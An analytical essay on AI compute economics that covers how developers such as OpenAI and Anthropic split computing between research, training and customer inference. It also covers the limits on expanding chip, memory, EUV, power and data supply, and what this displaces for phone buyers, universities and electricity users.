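Anthropic's prospectus gives newer and better evidence. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, while at most $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion on free users. The calculation relies partly on estimates, and the company's own use includes ordinary office work.

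Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that leading developers have used about 50% of their computing for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading developer in 2027 will use 35% for experiments, 20% for generating training data and 5% to 10% for running AI researchers. It appears to give about 20% each to training runs and outside customers, since the shares wouldn't otherwise add up to 100%.

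| | Research, training and internal use | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 71% | 29% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44% paying, 5% free |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% paying, 7% free |
| Leading developers, Patel's estimate | 60% | 40% |
| Leading developer in 2027, AI 2027's forecast | about 80% | about 20% |

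These divisions look close to what the formula recommends when *c* is around 1 or a little higher, but only if every experiment counts as training. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research in 2024, only about $0.5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. Compared with $2 billion of inference, that is a training share of 20%, which implies a *c* of 0.25. Counting all the research implies a *c* of 2.5, so the accounts can't show whether OpenAI divided its spending well.

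Final runs are a small part of research spending at other companies too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers that had published their accounts before selling shares. It compares each company's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released about three months later.

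| | Spending on research and training computing | Share that went on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that is catching up can copy what already works, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that idea, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, and Denain and Wu had to guess what those cost to train. Still, if most of the money goes on finding out what works, as the pattern at all three companies suggests, a rival that learns the answer can build a similar model for a fraction of the cost.

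The largest developers have enough capacity for much bigger final runs. Patel says that pretraining Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when Anthropic had multiple gigawatts. If it had 2 gigawatts, the run used less than a tenth of the company's capacity for a sixth of a year, or less than 2% of a year's computing. He says runs aren't larger because developers find it hard to put enough chips in one place and to coordinate training between sites, and because having the model make more attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't always improve it.

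### Training by running the model

Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and running models harder to define, because a model has to write answers during training before the developer can reward the correct ones. Writing an answer takes the same calculations whether it is for training or for a customer.

Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as writing one, so writing takes about a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on everything the model writes. Writing takes more than a quarter of the chips' time, though, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they write. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of peak for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. If chips reach 30% of peak when training and 10% when writing, writing takes half of their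 time. If the developer also trains on only one of every four answers, writing takes 80%.

Synthetic data has the same effect, because one model generates text to train another. So do AI systems that write code or run experiments for the developer's own researchers. This work is technically inference, but it doesn't serve customers.

The overlap makes it easier to move chips between uses, but it also makes a cap on training's share harder to enforce. An inspector who could see only that a chip was running a finished model wouldn't know whether the answers were going to a customer or into the next model's training, so the cap would have to be based on how the answers are used.

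### Which way the division is moving

Patel says most people expect inference to take most of the computing. Unlike training costs, inference costs grow with the number of customers, and reasoning models raise them further by writing much more before they answer. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord argues that many ideas about governing AI would have to change if computing shifted from larger pretraining runs to more inference. Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis but points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a task that needs expensive inference this year may be cheap next year.

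Patel expects the share of chips serving customers to fall, a view he calls "very non-consensus". As each megawatt that serves customers earns more, a developer can fund more research while using fewer of its chips to serve customers, and Patel thinks executives and boards would rather build AGI than pay dividends. He says the shift has already begun. By August 2026, Anthropic was adding more computing each month while its revenue was growing by less than before, so he concludes that more of the new chips were going to research.

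That evidence is indirect, since revenue could also have slowed because customers were getting more computing for their money. The prospectus is better evidence for his view. Paying customers' share of Anthropic's computing fell from at most 44% to at most 27% in a year. But inference rose from 29% of OpenAI's computing in 2024 to about half in 2025. The two leading companies moved in opposite directions, so the industry has no clear trend yet.

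The two predictions also conflict less than they seem to. Like most people, Patel thinks most computing will go to running models, but he expects much of that use to be for training. Running models could therefore take most of the chips' time while a shrinking share of that time goes to customers.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), doubted that shareholders would accept this. If a developer with 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 raised training's share from 60% to 70%, it would have 2 fewer gigawatts for serving customers. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the developer would give up $200 billion in annual revenue, and its investors would ask why it needs to spend even more on training.

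The loss would probably be smaller than that. To sell 2 more gigawatts of AI, a developer might have to lower its price, although Anthropic says customer demand exceeds the computing it has (The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026)). A developer can also rent extra chips instead of taking them from customers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and $5 billion of its computing that quarter came from expensive short-term contracts. Dylan Patel says SpaceX has sold capacity for as much as $40 million per megawatt a year. At that price, 2 gigawatts would cost $80 billion a year, though that much capacity may not be available to rent.

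He answers the objection by arguing that better AI will earn more later, though he admits that developers aren't calculating this. Anthropic seems to believe it. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Rijo reports that by November the company was warning investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If AI systems doing research are becoming that productive, the chips that run them could be worth more than chips that serve customers.

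Anthropic's shareholders have little power to limit how much it spends on training. A company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the law requires Anthropic to weigh its public mission against shareholders' profits. Investors who dislike the spending can sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money later.

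Anthropic can move chips from customers to research for a while before running short of money. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $80 billion more in November, while $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from September. But about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, more than twice those funds combined, so it can keep moving chips to research only if the remaining customers pay much more or investors put in more money.

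## How fast the supply of computing can grow

A developer can get more computing by taking chips from other users or by waiting for factories to make new ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. The deal gave Anthropic more computing without adding to the world's stock.

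A developer can expand its computing capacity faster than the world does by taking a larger share of existing chips, but only until it has most of them. After that, its growth depends on how quickly the world can make chips, build data centres and find electricity for them.

### How long developers can outgrow the world

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through a simple example. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI chips and quadruple their computing every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. Then

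their share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five (Epoch AI rounds this to about 80%). It would pass 100% after 5.6 years.

The date depends heavily on how fast the stock grows. The stock tripled in 2025, but by November 2026 growth had slowed to 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI had expected 2.3 times a year in its 2025 report on AI in 2030. The table also shows the five leading developers, which started from 38% at the end of 2025.

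| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Two developers' share after 2.5 years | Time until two developers use everything | Time until five developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 41% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 2.6 times | 59% | 3.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 2.3 times | 80% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

Developers will have to slow down before they reach 100% of the world's computing capacity, because other companies hold many of the remaining chips under long contracts or need them for their own products.

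A single training run has more room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs of 2025 each used about 2.5% of the world's installed computing capacity while they ran. If the computing used by the largest runs keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity grows 2.3-fold, one run would need every chip in the world after five and a half years.

### What it would cost to keep going

Once developers have nearly all the chips, they can quadruple their computing every year only if the world's stock quadruples every year too. The computing that a dollar buys has historically risen about 30% a year, so spending would have to grow 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). In 2025, companies installed 2.7 times as much new computing as in 2024, while the biggest buyers' spending rose 70%, which implies that a dollar bought about 60% more. If that rate continued, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold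 a year. Both figures support Epoch AI's claim that capital expenditure would have to more than double annually.

Capital expenditure on AI is about $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $39 trillion in 2030, more than a third of current gross world product. If it grew 3.1-fold a year, it would reach about $90 trillion. Neither is possible unless AI has made the world economy much larger by then.

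The stock of computing would keep growing even if spending on chips levelled off. Suppose spending stops growing after a year in which the stock grew 2.6-fold, and each dollar continues to buy 30% more computing every year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow by 80%, 58% and 48% over the next three years.

### Forecasts to 2029

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dylan Patel forecast that the world would add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. He called 80 gigawatts an upper bound for 2028, so his forecast of 70 is already optimistic.

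We can convert this into chips by starting with the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, which drew about 18 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of power to chips. We assume that a gigawatt installed in 2026 holds 1 million H100-equivalents, as in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster, and that each later year's chips do 28% more computing per watt than the previous year's, the average annual improvement from 2010 to 2024.

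| End of year | Added (gigawatts) | Total (gigawatts) | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 18 | 16 million | |
| 2026 | 30 | 48 | 46 million | 2.9 times |
| 2027 | 50 | 98 | 110 million | 2.4 times |
| 2028 | 70 | 168 | 225 million | 2.0 times |
| 2029 | 95 | 263 | 424 million | 1.9 times |

The podcast's host added up the forecasts and got more than 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Patel agreed, but reaching that total would require a much larger starting stock. Patel said that new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. According to Epoch AI's figures for rated speed, a gigawatt of Blackwell servers does only about 1.7 times as much as a gigawatt of H100s. If Patel's figure is right for training, the stock will grow faster than the table shows.

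Even with this optimistic build-out, the 2026 example looks too generous to the developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% and quadrupled their computing every year, they would have 47% of the stock in the table by the end of 2027 and 91% by the end of 2028.

Patel reaches a similar date by looking at contracts. He expects the two companies to take up to half of the computing added in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable AI computing by the end of 2028. But he doubts that they could reach a combined 100 gigawatts by then, which he says would take 70% to 80% of that year's additions. His figures imply an even larger share. They would have a little over 30 gigawatts at the end of 2027, so they would need nearly all of the 70 gigawatts added in 2028 and would have to outbid almost every other buyer in the world to get it.

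### The price of 100 gigawatts a year

The host put the cost of adding 100 gigawatts in a year at $5 trillion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Patel replied that this covers only the computing equipment, and that the full cost would be $7 trillion to $10 trillion because companies have to build ahead. If they plan to add 150 gigawatts the next year and 200 the year after, they already need to be constructing buildings for the 150 and power plants for the 200.

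His lower figure is easy to reproduce. Epoch AI gives about $12 billion for the buildings of a one-gigawatt data centre, and Patel gives $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion for a gigawatt of power plants:

$5 trillion + 150 × $12 billion + 200 × ($1.5 to $3.5 billion) ≈ $7.1 to $7.5 trillion

The starting figure may be too high, though. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a complete one-gigawatt data centre, 100 gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion, before counting any spending on capacity for later years. Patel's own model includes only $11 trillion of capital expenditure from 2024 to 2029. He expects over $1 trillion in 2026, about $2 trillion in 2027 and $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028. That leaves at most $5 trillion for 2029, when he expects additions of nearly 100 gigawatts. Spending that year therefore looks more likely to be about $4 trillion to $5 trillion, or about 4% of gross world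 product.

### The 2024 estimates

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within a run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

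The researchers concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be possible. That still looks reasonable, since such a run would occupy, for three months, a tenth of the 424 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2029. They expected power to run short first, then chips, but that order has probably changed.

### Chips and memory

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. To make the most advanced chips, they need machines that print patterns on the wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them.

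In March 2026, Patel calculated how many of these machines AI needs. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, and each passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. The chips also need 6,000 slightly older wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, which bring the total to about 2 million passes. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

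2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. The world had 250 to 300 machines at the start of 2026, and ASML was making about 70 a year. Patel expects ASML's output to rise to just over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700 machines. That would be enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines made nothing else. If half of their time went to chips for phones, ordinary computers and other products, they could make 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year, roughly his forecast for 2029.

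Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they supply costs around $50 billion. Buyers could afford to pay much more for the machines, but even with more money, it would take a long time to increase production. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from Carl Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people make them. Other parts have to move fast and still line up to within about a nanometre. In August he said that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would help, but that every other supplier would need funding to expand too, and he didn't expect that to happen within the next three years.

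Chipmakers could also use older factories that don't need EUV light. The host pointed out that Nvidia's A100, made with an older process, has about a third of the 16-bit speed of a much newer chip. Patel replied that the gap is larger in practice, because older designs need more chips for the same job and lose time passing data between them. He said Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as the previous generation at running some models, even though Nvidia made both on similar processes. That figure applies to answering users quickly, so it probably overstates the gap for training. Older factories could still add useful capacity if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra chips and electricity.

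The main limit on chip production will be factory space at first, and EUV machines later. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has finished data centres in eight months. According to Patel, when Google asked its manufacturer, TSMC, for more chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

Memory is in especially short supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. It takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so giving up a gigabyte of phone memory makes room for only a quarter to a third of a gigabyte of the high-bandwidth kind. Ordinary memory is cheaper to make but too slow to keep the processor busy. In the same space along a chip's edge, it delivers at most 128 gigabytes a second, compared with about 2,500 for the newest high-bandwidth memory. Memory companies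 lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. Patel doesn't expect the next factories to add much supply until late 2027 or 2028.

The easier limits on chip production can be relaxed quickly, as happened with packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. In 2024, Epoch AI considered packaging and memory the main obstacles to making more AI chips. TSMC was then raising its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 by the end of 2024. By 2026, Patel was saying that packaging was no longer a bottleneck.

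The 2024 report calculated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer to do a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. On Patel's forecast, the world's stock passes that number by the end of 2027. The report's central estimate of what chipmakers could supply was much higher, with about 100 million available for a single developer's run after subtracting the chips that rivals and customers would use. If the world has 424 million at the end of 2029, one developer would need almost a quarter of them to have that many for its run.

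### Electricity

The 2024 report's central estimate was that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. The report relied mostly on electricity companies' plans and warned that its figures might be too cautious. Patel now expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026 alone, about 70% of it in the United States.

Connecting a large data centre to the grid is slow. Requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI, and new transmission lines typically take about ten years. Developers have avoided much of this delay by generating electricity on site. Patel counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. Some sites use ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries.

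These power sources often cost more than a large gas plant, but electricity is a small part of a data centre's total cost. Paying $3,500 per kilowatt for power equipment instead of $1,500 adds $2 billion, or 4%, to the cost of a $50 billion data centre. By contrast, paying 4% more for chips cannot provide a new EUV machine next month.

The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because it has to meet demand on the hottest days. Patel thinks batteries and reserve power stations could free up 200 gigawatts in the United States by covering those peaks, though he admits the regulations make this hard. Norris and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, make a lower estimate that data centres could use 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if they agreed to cut their consumption for 22 hours a year.

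Construction workers may be harder to find than generators. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At the same ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers. Patel calls labour "a humongous constraint" and expects factories in Asia to assemble larger sections of data centres, so fewer people have to work on site. Local opposition could also slow construction, even where a company has the workers and the money.

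### Training data

Pretraining uses extra computing best when the model and its training text grow together. The largest known text collections in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the web contains roughly 500 trillion, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on what one counts. Training a model with 30 times as many parameters on 30 times as much text takes 900 times as much computing, so the web could supply enough text for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 160 times Grok 4's.

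At current rates of growth, the largest training runs would use up the supply of public human-written text around 2029. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI agreed that this could happen before 2030 but didn't expect it to stop training runs from growing. Images, video and audio might increase the supply of training data tenfold or more, if training on them helps enough.

Synthetic data could also help with a shortage of text. Epoch AI estimates that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, started with tens of millions of tokens of problems and answers from people and generated trillions of tokens of attempts. Generating and checking attempts takes computing, so a shortage of text could increase the demand for chips. It is still uncertain how far this can go in subjects where a computer can't check the answers.

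### Delays within a run and training across sites

In each training step, computers process a batch of text and then adjust the model's parameters. Many chips can split a batch between them, but they have to finish one adjustment before starting the next. Adding chips therefore stops speeding up training once communication between them keeps each step from getting any shorter. Developers can use larger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch adds little to the improvement from each step.

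This limit is far above the others in the 2024 estimates. It matters more if developers spread a training run over data centres far apart to find enough electricity, because the sites have to exchange their adjustments to the model after every batch.

Epoch AI tested this with a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread across 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens, about four times the 2024 estimate for all the text on the web. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training would take about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step would have to take about 4.8 seconds.

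Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the adjustments takes almost another 0.2 seconds, even with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable between neighbouring sites. The total is about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of a training step, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost $410 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion for the buildings and servers.

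The batch size is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI extrapolated it from smaller experiments, while DeepSeek-V3, a large model, used at most 63 million tokens per batch. If batches couldn't be larger than that, a 100-day run would have to complete each step in 0.27 seconds, and adding 0.22 seconds of communication to each step would lengthen the run by about 80 days. Companies could reduce the communication time with more fibre, but not below the time light takes to travel the distance.

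There is some practical evidence that training across sites works. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread out, because each site can generate answers largely on its own. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it, because more sites mean more permits, more failures and more complicated software.

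### The longest useful run

A developer with too few chips could let them train for longer, but chips and methods improve in the meantime, and a rival that starts later can overtake it. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods during the run. If these improve by a factor of *G* each year, a run lasting *L* years gives effective compute proportional to

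*L* × *G*^(−*L*)

This is highest when *L* is 1 ÷ ln *G*. If computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold, *G* is 3.9 and the best length is 0.73 years, or about nine months. Developers also keep increasing their budgets, and if spending on training grows 2.5-fold a year, the best length falls to about five months.

These results fit Epoch AI's assumption that runs in 2030 will last between two and nine months. A developer that could switch to better chips and methods during a run would have less reason to end it. Without that ability, a run ten times larger needs nearly ten times the computing speed, which the developer has to get from other users, its own experiments or new production.

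### Which limits matter first

On the 2026 evidence, shortages of memory and factory space limit chip production most in 2026 and 2027, and a shortage of EUV machines probably will from 2028 or 2029. Electricity is hard to get in some places, but companies with enough money can often find another source within a year or two. Developers may run short of training text around the end of the decade. Delays within a training run matter mainly if developers spread it across many distant sites.

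Much of the evidence that chips have replaced power as the main limit comes from Patel. There is good reason to believe him, because chip factories and EUV machines take a long time to build. But a few years ago people in the industry were just as worried about packaging, which turned out to be fairly easy to expand.

Limits on borrowing may also stop growth before physical supply does. In Patel's model, companies borrow about $5 trillion of the $11 trillion they spend by 2029. The big technology companies already spend nearly all the cash they earn, so lenders or regulators could slow the expansion even if factories could still make more chips.

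### Why the speed of expansion matters

How much training is worth doing in a given year depends on how many chips exist by then. Epoch AI's hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 10 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. Those chips would make up 22% of the projected stock at the end of 2026, 9% a year later and under 5% at the end of 2028. The run would have to displace a large part of the world's other AI work in 2026, but by 2028 it could use a fraction of one year's new chips.

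Computing also costs more at short notice. At $12.5 million per megawatt per year, a gigawatt costs $3.4 billion for 100 days. At the $40 million per megawatt per year that some buyers paid for computing at short notice in 2026, it costs $11 billion. A training run worth $8 billion is therefore a good investment only if the developer ordered its computing in advance.

With chips improving 1.3-fold a year and training methods threefold, a $1 billion training run would cost about $260 million a year later for the same result. Training now makes sense only if having the model a year sooner is worth more than the $740 million saved by waiting. That saving was about 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue in late 2026, so it would rarely make sense for the company to wait. The saving would shrink if every developer waited, because much of the improvement in methods comes from the experiments they would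 be putting off.

The decision has to be made even earlier if it requires new factories. Memory plants ordered in 2026 start to affect supply around 2028, and a large increase in the number of EUV machines would take longer. If training in 2030 will justify much more computing than the present supply chain can provide, someone has to pay for the extra capacity years before anyone knows how good the models of 2030 will be.

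## What other uses of chips, power and money are given up

The opportunity cost of a training run is the best other use of the same chips, electricity, workers and money. If a factory already makes as many memory chips as it can, a developer that buys more of them leaves fewer for phones. If the factory has time to expand, phone makers may lose nothing, and the opportunity cost is whatever the builders and engineers who expand it would otherwise have made.

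Most cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose a developer buys a little more memory, which pushes up the price. Let *h* be the fraction of all memory that other buyers take. For each 1% rise in the price, they buy *d* percent less and factories make *s* percent more. Then

share of the developer's extra memory that comes from other buyers = *h* × *d* ÷ (*s* + *h* × *d*)

If *h* and *d* are both 0.5 and factories can hardly expand, so that *s* is 0.1, other buyers give up 71% of what the developer gets. If *s* is 2, they give up only 11%. These values are made up, but the memory market in 2026 looks much more like the first case and could move towards the second once new factories open.

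AI developers compete with other people for new chips, memory, electricity, skilled workers and capital. Most of the world's existing hardware is not part of this competition. Old phones and laptops have too little memory and far too slow a connection to train a frontier model, so nobody gives up anything by leaving them unused.

### Chips and memory

In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor chips, according to Epoch AI. Few others want high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, so the 90% share takes little away from other users directly. AI competes with other uses a step earlier, when memory companies decide whether to use a wafer for AI memory or ordinary memory.

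Processors are becoming scarce too. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI takes just under 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips if it moved a quarter of the phone industry's wafers on that process to AI.

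Estimates of AI's share of memory vary a lot, depending on what they count. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* says data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, but that includes memory for ordinary servers unrelated to AI. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) gives AI nearly 20% of capacity for DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. That figure counts fast memory such as the kind next to AI processors.

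Evertiq (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise about 270% in 2026, to about six times their mid-2025 level. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone makers' memory costs rose about 350% in a year and forecasts no recovery in phone sales before 2028.

Phone companies shipped 72 million fewer phones in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026) gives IDC's figures by maker, grouped here:

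| Phones shipped, July to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung and Apple | 121 million | 115 million | −5% |
| Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo | 110 million | 75 million | −32% |
| All others | 96 million | 65 million | −33% |

Samsung and Apple, which sell most of the expensive phones, account for only 8% of the fall. Their rivals sell many more cheap phones, and memory is a bigger part of a cheap phone's price. The same thing happened to tablets in India, where total shipments fell only 3.8% in the second quarter but shipments of tablets under 20,000 rupees (a little over $200) fell 43%, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global PC Shipments Fall 22.4% To 55.4 Million In Q3 2026*.

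PC shipments also fell by more than 20%. In the Hindustan Times' *PC shipments register sharp decline as buyers hold off*, Gartner blames higher prices and rules out excess stock as a cause, while IDC says sellers had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises. If IDC is right, some of the fall reflects that earlier buying, and the quarter's figure overstates the loss. But both firms agree that prices are holding down demand. The trend is also worse than Gartner (2026) expected in February, when it forecast falls of 10.4% in PC shipments and 8.4% in phone shipments over the year.

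### How much of this is due to training

A rough calculation shows how many phones a training run displaces. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Since that takes three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory, the same wafers could have made 240 to 320 gigabytes for phones, enough for 30 to 40 phones with 8 gigabytes each. The Grok 4 run would keep about 110,000 H100s busy for 90 days in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 6% of a four-year working life:

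110,000 × 0.06 × (30 to 40) ≈ 200,000 to 270,000 phones

That is less than 0.4% of the fall in a single quarter. The chips that the five leading developers used for research and training at the end of 2025 contained enough memory for roughly 90 to 125 million phones, but companies bought them over several years, and bought some of them before memory ran short.

Running models for customers also uses memory. UDN's *AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢*, which reports TrendForce's outlook for the end of 2026, says companies now buy storage drives for data centres mainly to run models rather than to train them. A cap on training would therefore help phone buyers only if developers bought fewer chips, instead of using the same chips to serve customers.

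AI companies pay the higher prices too. Memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will rise from 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while their total spending rises by half. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would then fall from 53% to 48% of the 2026 total. That makes the 68% hard to believe, but even a smaller increase would mean that much of the extra money buys no extra training.

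### Renting a chip

Someone who wants AI chips for other work can usually still rent them, but at a higher price. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the year's rise in hourly rental prices at about 30%. Later figures from the data company Ornn, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200.

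These figures come through Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, and reports of them conflict. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives rent increases of 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. Its figures range from 9% to 143%, and Asianet gives the same range for how far rents were above the level normal depreciation would predict, so the Russian article may have confused that measure with the rise in rents. Rents rose in both reports. They had fallen earlier in the year, and at one point the H100 and B200 were about 23% cheaper to rent than in January.

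Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay rents of $25 million to $50 million a year per megawatt to get 70% of new computing in 2028, two to four times the usual price now. Everyone else would have to match those rents or go without.

Whether this is a loss to society depends on what training displaces. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025 ran the systems that choose posts and adverts. Most people wouldn't miss slightly better adverts, but the same kinds of chips also run models that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins.

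### Science

Universities have very little of this hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers in 2024 and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248 H100s. One percent of the computing capacity the five developers used for research and training at the end of 2025 would equal about 31,000 H100s, or 125 clusters the size of Marlowe.

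When chip rents rise, a fixed grant buys less computing time. At $2 an hour, a grant of $100,000 pays for 50,000 hours on an H100. After a 35% increase, it pays for about 37,000. A project that needed the full 50,000 has to shrink or wait for more money.

Some of the most valuable scientific models need little computing, though. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead, on 32 chips in about four weeks, or about 21,500 chip-hours. GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Grok 4's training run took at least 234 million chip-hours, more than 10,000 times as many. Because GraphCast's chips were slower than H100s, the difference in computation is even larger.

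Developers would give up almost nothing by leaving room for thousands of projects like GraphCast, so there is no good reason for science to go short of computing capacity. But holding back one frontier run wouldn't produce 10,000 weather models, because scientists also need data, money and trained people. GraphCast came from a company that had built its chips and much of its expertise for commercial AI.

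Chip designers have also made their products less useful for some science. Simulations of the climate or an aircraft wing often need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't. Nvidia's H100 can do about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while its B300, which is three years newer, can do a little over 1 trillion. Nvidia used the chip area this freed for faster AI arithmetic, so a laboratory's old simulations may run more slowly on the newest chip.

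AI developers also compete with universities for researchers. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and Meta offered leading researchers enormous pay in 2025. Many researchers in industry probably do more valuable work with more computing, but they publish less of it and teach fewer students.

### Electricity, bills and emissions

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of global use, according to the International Energy Agency. Their use rose 17% in 2025, to about 485 terawatt-hours, most of it for ordinary computing. The AI chips operating at the end of 2025 drew about 18 gigawatts, or 158 terawatt-hours over a full year. Research and training at the five developers would take 19% of that, or 30 terawatt-hours, about 0.1% of the world's electricity.

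The effects on electricity bills are local. A new customer who uses existing wires and power stations helps pay the grid's large fixed costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less since 2019 in American states where demand grew faster.

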